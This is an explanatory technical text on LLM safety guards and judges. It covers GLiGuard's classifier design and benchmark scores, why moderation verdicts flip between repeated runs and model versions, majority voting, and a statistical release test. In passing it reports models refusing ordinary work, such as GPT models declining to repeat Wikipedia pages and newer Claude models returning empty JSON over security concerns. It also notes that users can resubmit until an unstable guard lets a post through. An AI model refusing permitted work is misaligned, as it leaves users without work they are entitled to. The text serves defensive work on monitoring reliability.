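GLiGuard, a 0.3-billion-parameter model from Fastino Labs, uses a classifier head to fill in a whole verdict at once, without generating text. It reads the task names, the possible labels and the message together, in both directions, and a small network then scores each label. The scores for "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1. Each of the 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies gets a separate score, and the program selects those that score at least 0.5.

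GLiGuard always outputs the right fields, and it can't refuse, wrap its answer in a code fence or run out of output tokens. But the fields can contradict each other, for example when the main label is "safe" and a harm category scores above 0.5. By default, a fixed rule then changes the label to "unsafe". This rule raised average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7, but on OpenAI's moderation set it lowered F1 from 73.0 to 69.0 by adding false alarms.

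Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with six larger guards and timed three of them on an A100 graphics processor.

| Guard | Parameters | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Time for 64 tokens | Time for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 85 ms | 314 ms |

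PolyGuard had the best average on prompts, 89.4, so GLiGuard comes close to guards more than 20 times its size. GLiGuard's second place on responses depends on one test set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and no other guard exceeded 70.5. On the other three sets, it averaged 82.1, compared with 88.5 for WildGuard. Several of the same guards scored around 90 on a filtered version of SafeRLHF in Lek and colleagues' tests, so how the data was prepared may explain part of the gap.

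Zaratiana and colleagues claim that GLiGuard has up to 16.6 times lower delay and 16.2 times higher throughput than Qwen3Guard 8B, which writes a structured answer. ShieldGemma is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard but took a fifth of the time on short messages, because it writes only one token. GLiGuard's delay is about three to four times lower than ShieldGemma's. Its throughput is 3 times higher when the guards process one message at a time and about 13 times higher when they process 16 at once. The larger guards ran on a general-purpose library, so faster serving software would probably narrow the gap.

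GLiGuard labels a blocked message with a category such as "violence" but doesn't explain the decision, so the user can't see which words caused it and a reviewer has no explanation to check. This matters because single words often cause wrong verdicts. GLiGuard flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories.

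GLiGuard is also much less flexible about policy. A developer can choose which of the supported tasks to run, and the labels are part of the input, but the model was trained on one fixed set of categories. Zaratiana and colleagues leave other moderation schemes to future work. A platform that forbids selling prescription drugs but permits complaints about their price would need a rule with an exception, and there is no evidence that GLiGuard can apply one. The platform could still use GLiGuard to screen all messages for common hazards and use a general model to apply its own rules.

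## When repeated runs or a new model version change the verdict

A guard's label for the same message can change from one call to the next, or when the vendor replaces the model.

### Why identical requests can differ

The most obvious reason a verdict changes between repeated runs is sampling. At temperature 1, the serving software picks each token with the probability the model assigns it, so a guard that gives "block" a probability of 0.9 and "safe" 0.1 returns "safe" on about one call in ten.

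Hosted models still vary at temperature 0, which should prevent this. Ayyagari names three likely causes, but couldn't test them from outside the vendors' servers. One is that computers round decimal numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the last digits. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers.

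Another possible cause is specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which sub-networks process a token. The vendor may also send the second request to different hardware.

These effects are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. If "safe" has a probability of 0.50001 and "block" 0.49999, a change in the fifth decimal place can reverse the label. Reversals are probably more likely when a guard writes its reason first, because a near-tie between two words anywhere in the reason can change the rest of the text, including the label.

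### How often verdicts flip

To measure the flip rate, a developer classifies each item several times and counts the pairs of runs that disagree. Suppose a guard returns "block" on nine of ten runs and "safe" on one. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and the odd run disagrees with nine others, so the item's flip rate is 9/45, or 20%. More generally, if a guard has two labels and returns its usual one with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability

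$$2p(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.9$, this is 18%. The flip rate of a whole test set is the average over its items.

Ayyagari measured flip rates for four LLM judges at temperature 0. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, making each comparison ten times. The questions came from two standard sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
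|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The averages combine items that always get the same verdict with items whose verdict changes often. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs had different verdicts. The other judges had similar rates on their own inconsistent items (34% to 40%), so the judges differed mainly in how many such items they had. A guard's labels are probably also stable for greetings and explicit threats but unstable for borderline posts.

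Haiku's low rate may not carry over to other tasks. Haiku's flip rate was 2.9% in the pilot study, which used a different pair of answers and took the verdict as text. Ayyagari also didn't turn off caching, in which a server reuses a stored answer, so the true rates may be higher than those in the table. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and they compared the quality of answers rather than moderating content.

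*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that general models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their moderation verdicts when given the same cases again, compared with 1.0% or less for Jev, a commercial model that only chooses among listed answers.

Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more consistent across repeated runs, but how much depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), going from temperature 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict changed between runs on 7 of 29 questions.

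Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests, and found a flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These rates are probably the share of prompts on which the decision changed at least once. At temperature 0, a single run agreed with the combined result of many runs 98.7% of the time, so two runs could disagree at most 2.6% of the time. Flip rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define them the same way and use the same number of runs.

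#### What flips mean for users

Random flips mostly cancel out over a large test set. Individual verdicts from Ayyagari's judges kept changing, but no judge's overall verdict on whether a model beat the reference ever did. Likewise, a guard's recall on 1,000 harmful messages would be almost the same from one run to the next.

Individual users still notice the flips. Two people who post the same joke may get different results, and someone whose post the guard blocks can resubmit it. If the guard blocks the post 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The program can prevent this for exact copies by storing and reusing each verdict, but a user who changes one word gets a new verdict.

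### Models without a temperature setting

Some newer models don't let developers set the temperature. When Verma tested nine models in August 2026, the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting and ran at their vendors' defaults. Developers who use these models can't follow the usual advice to set a guard's temperature to 0, and they have to remove the setting from existing requests.

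Losing the temperature setting probably affects a guard's consistency more than its strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models grade essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For the 11 models tested at both, the higher temperature caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores but moved no model's average score by more than 9 points. A developer whose model has no temperature setting should therefore measure the flip rate at the default and decide whether it is low enough for the product.

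### Voting

If the flip rate is too high, the program can classify each message three times and use the majority label. For a guard that returns its usual label with probability $p$ on each independent run, the majority is the usual label with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers three matching runs, and the second covers two matching runs and one that differs.

| Chance of the usual label on one run | Two runs disagree | Majority of three gives the usual label |
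|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 18% | 97.2% |
| 70% | 42% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting across repeated runs helps most with messages whose verdicts were already fairly stable. Of the Arena-Hard items where Gemini's verdict changed between runs, half had a split of 7 to 3 or closer, and a vote across three runs would still leave many of those unstable.

If the first two runs agree, the program can skip the third, since it can't change the result. With a flip rate of 5%, voting then takes an average of 2.05 calls per message instead of one. Repeating only the messages that the guard flags takes fewer calls, because on the platform in the earlier example it flags 24,400 messages in a million. This removes some unstable false alarms, but it never rechecks the messages the guard missed. A guard with three labels can also return a different label on each of the three runs,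 in which case "review" is the natural choice.

Voting doesn't correct a guard that is usually wrong about a message. Suppose a guard labels the offer of sixty leftover pills "safe" on 90% of runs. A single call gives the right label 10% of the time, and a majority of three gives it 2.8% of the time. Similarly, Sunkavalli found that averaging a few scores from one model made essay scores repeatable, but on three of four English essay sets, even the most accurate model was further from a trained human's scores than a second trained human was.

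### What a new version changes

Sunkavalli's main experiment is the most thorough evidence on the effect of replacing one model version with another, although it concerns essay grading, not moderation. Twelve models each graded 977 Brazilian school essays three times, and the study compared five pairs of older and newer models. It measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

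| Older and newer model | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | 0.32, then 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | 0.36, then 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | 0.36, then 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18, then 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38, then 0.38 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance could explain, and even the smallest was twice the largest effect of temperature. Agreement with people clearly rose in two pairs and fell in two, while the result for the Llama pair was inconclusive. The results didn't support Sunkavalli's prediction that new versions would become stricter or more lenient without any change in agreement.

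The direction of change was also unpredictable between versions of the same vendor's model. Sonnet became more lenient with version 4.5 and much stricter with 4.6. A guard's risk scores could shift in the same way. If a program blocks messages that score above 0.7 and a new version gives higher scores, the program will block more messages even though nobody changed the policy or the threshold.

A shift in average score is fairly easy to correct. Sunkavalli estimated each version's average error from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, which removed almost all of the apparent 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. This couldn't fix the order of essays that a model had ranked wrongly. Similarly, resetting a guard's threshold using labelled messages restores the old false-positive rate, but recall at that rate may be higher or lower than before.

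Changing the prompt may not restore the old behaviour. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 as reviewers of scientific papers. When the prompt explained that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 still recommended accepting 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 only 12%. The models disagreed on 19 papers, and Opus 5.5 was stricter on all of them. After each of three changes to the prompts, the gap between the models was still 43 to 79 percentage points. The test used few papers. Other versions came out between these two, so a single upgrade might have a smaller effect.

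### Version comparisons on safety labels

There is less evidence on how a new version changes a guard's labels. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on hate speech. Both received the same definitions and returned their labels as JSON with an enforced schema. The paper scored each model by averaging its F1 for hateful texts and its F1 for all others.

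| Test set | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written to fool classifiers | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 69.1 | 68.2 |
| Posts from Twitter and Gab | 67.7 | 77.6 |
| Constructed test cases | 97.4 | 97.6 |

GPT-6 Sol scored almost ten points higher than Luna on one test set and about one point lower on the set of constructed cases. A developer who tested only on the constructed cases would have seen little difference. But Luna and Sol are different products within OpenAI's range, so the model generation may not explain the gap.

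*Same Attack, Different Judge* tests three successive versions of GLM, a Chinese general-purpose model. Their recall was 89%, 81% and 88%, and their false-positive rates were 12%, 9% and 12%. Each figure comes from only 100 requests and is uncertain by several points, so the drop and recovery could be chance.

#### Tracking models over time

Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed in 2023 that ChatGPT's behaviour changed substantially within months, as Ayyagari notes. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Pozzobon in which scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models under test.

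In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked how often GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek refused to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages from July to September 2025. They also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a model trained specifically as a guard. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less.

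Other changes came without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The second increase came from only two pages, and the scheduled test ran each page once per round, so random flips could explain part of these increases.

To check, Dai and colleagues ran four pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model openly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but never did so for "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the scheduled runs. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased.

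These refusals are only indirect evidence about guards, because a guard has to label a text, not repeat it. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals also included the text's length as a reason. The moderation endpoint's results are more directly relevant but hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues describe the endpoint as constant between public updates, yet their results list 92 pages (2.95%) that it flagged in some rounds but not others.

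### Aliases, snapshots and retired models

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, while an alias is a name the vendor can point to a newer version. Dai and colleagues used an alias, `omni-moderation-latest`, for OpenAI's moderation endpoint. If a guard uses an alias, its model version can change without any change to the guard's code.

Developers can't always tell which version of a model produced a response. Verma tested nine models and requested only one by its dated snapshot name. The server's responses included a dated version for two others, but only repeated the alias for the remaining six.

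Even a snapshot may change its behavior over time, because the vendor can change the software around it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed model version on moral questions in June and later repeated the test. The model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary care. It also reasoned before answering in all of the later runs, compared with 59% of the June runs. No setting in the request controls such changes, so the study recommends recording each test's date along with the model's name.

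A single changed answer is weaker evidence. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote database code that passed every test one day, but the code it wrote for the same task the next day failed one test. The study suggests that the vendor's infrastructure may have changed, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

Some changes affect the interface between the program and the model instead of the labels. They are usually easier to detect because they produce errors or unusable answers.

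| Change | What the program receives | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new version | Valid verdicts, some with different labels | Classify a fixed set of messages regularly |
| The vendor changes the servers behind a snapshot | Valid verdicts, some with different labels | Classify a fixed set of messages regularly |
| The vendor retires a model name | An error on every request | Set an alert for errors |
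| The new version rejects a setting, such as temperature or a forced tool call | An error on every request that includes the setting | Send a test request before switching |
| The new version formats its answers differently | Invalid or missing verdicts | Count format failures separately |

As an early warning, Sunkavalli had every model grade the same twelve essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on all twelve in one round because its provider had restricted access to the older model partway through the study. The restriction took effect gradually. One request succeeded 95 seconds after the first had failed, so a guard might briefly return a mix of verdicts and errors.

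Retiring a model version can also make it impossible to compare it with a newer one. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. While the current version is still available, developers should run their test messages through it and save the results.

After an upgrade, a model may add extra structure to its output or leave content out. *Test Before You Deploy* found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra objects in some tasks. When a prompt lacked some data, three newer Claude models returned empty JSON because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 filled it in. These were small tests on coding tasks, checked by hand. Adding a rule to a guard's policy wouldn't fix faults like these.

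### A release test

Before switching to a new version, a developer can compare it with the old one in five steps:

1. Collect messages from the platform and have people label them under the platform's policy.
2. Classify every message several times with each version, using the same prompt and schema.
3. Count refusals, truncated answers and invalid verdicts separately from wrong labels.
4. Calculate recall and the false-positive rate for each category.
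5. Test whether the new version's gains and losses differ by more than chance.

*RADE* (2026) recommends using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one for each update. The fixed set allows comparisons over time. Developers who keep adjusting a prompt to the same requests may improve it only for those requests, and the fresh set can reveal this. *RADE* measures the change between two versions as the share of requests whose outcome differs. Developers can then inspect those requests. A large share isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting old mistakes.

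Repeated runs show how much of the change is random. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used this method to study how the wording of a policy affects models that judge the safety of agents' actions. They ran each identical prompt three times, used the majority verdict as the reference and measured how often the runs disagreed. They then subtracted this random share from the flips they saw after rewording the policy:

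$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

Policy rewordings that people had certified as equivalent changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, in addition to random flips. Of these rewordings, moving an exception to the start of the policy had the largest effect on three of the four main models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no flips beyond the random ones.

A developer should test the new model version with the old prompt first. If both change at once, the developer can't tell which one changed the labels. If the new version needs a different request format, for example because it rejects forced tool calls, the developer can also run the old version with the new format.

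Missing verdicts can distort the comparison, so it is important to count them separately. Weng and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 300 items and could use only 245 because of parsing failures. If a developer dropped such items, a version that failed to return a readable verdict on the hardest messages could appear more accurate.

#### A worked example

Suppose each version classifies 1,000 test messages three times, and its label for a message is the majority verdict. The old version labels 900 messages correctly and the new one 870.

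| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 85 |

Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the fall could be chance. Like the earlier comparison of reason-first and label-first guards, it uses only the messages on which one version was right and the other wrong, here 60. With $b$ messages that became wrong and $c$ that became right, the statistic is

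$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(45-15)^2}{45+15} = 15$$

When there is no real difference, values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time, and values of 15 or more occur about once in 10,000 tests. Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of messages would give much weaker evidence, because a gap at least this large would then occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If a two-label guard has a flip rate of 5%, rerunning the old version would change about 50 of the 1,000 labels, so 60 changes between two single runs would be unremarkable. But random flips should correct about as many labels as they make wrong, so they can't easily explain a split of 45 to 15.

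The developer then needs to find out what caused the 45 new errors. If 30 of them are refusals that the test counted as wrong answers, only 15 labels changed from right to wrong, the same number that changed from wrong to right. The new version's labels would be as accurate as before, and the developer should look for the cause of the refusals.

If all 45 are wrong labels, the next step is to separate harmful from permitted messages. Suppose the set contains 500 of each.

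| | Became wrong | Became right | Effect | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 5 | 12 | Recall rises 1.4 points | 2.9 |
| Permitted messages | 40 | 3 | False-positive rate rises 7.4 points | 31.8 |

The new version clearly flags more permitted messages, while the gain in recall could be chance. On the platform with 5,000 harmful messages in a million, these changes would catch 70 more harmful messages and flag about 73,600 more permitted ones. The real numbers would probably be smaller if the test set contains more borderline messages than live traffic. If the guard returns a score, the developer can raise the threshold and rerun the test.

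#### Small categories and small test sets

Results for single categories need more caution because few verdicts change in each. If five verdicts in a category become wrong and none become right, an exact version of the test gives a probability of about 6%, so even this result could be chance. With six, the probability falls to about 3%. Testing many categories also produces false signals. With 14 categories and a 5% limit for each, there is about an even chance that at least one will look worse when nothing has changed. The developer can use a stricter limit, or collect more messages in any category that looks worse and test it again.

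A larger test set can detect smaller changes. If 6% of labels change, a set of 1,000 messages can detect a fall in accuracy as small as 1.6 points, but a set of 200 can detect only a fall of about 4 points or more. Changes in numerical scores can be detected with fewer items. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, although the smallest change needed about 100. A guard that returns a risk score could be monitored with a similar number of messages if its scores vary enough between messages.
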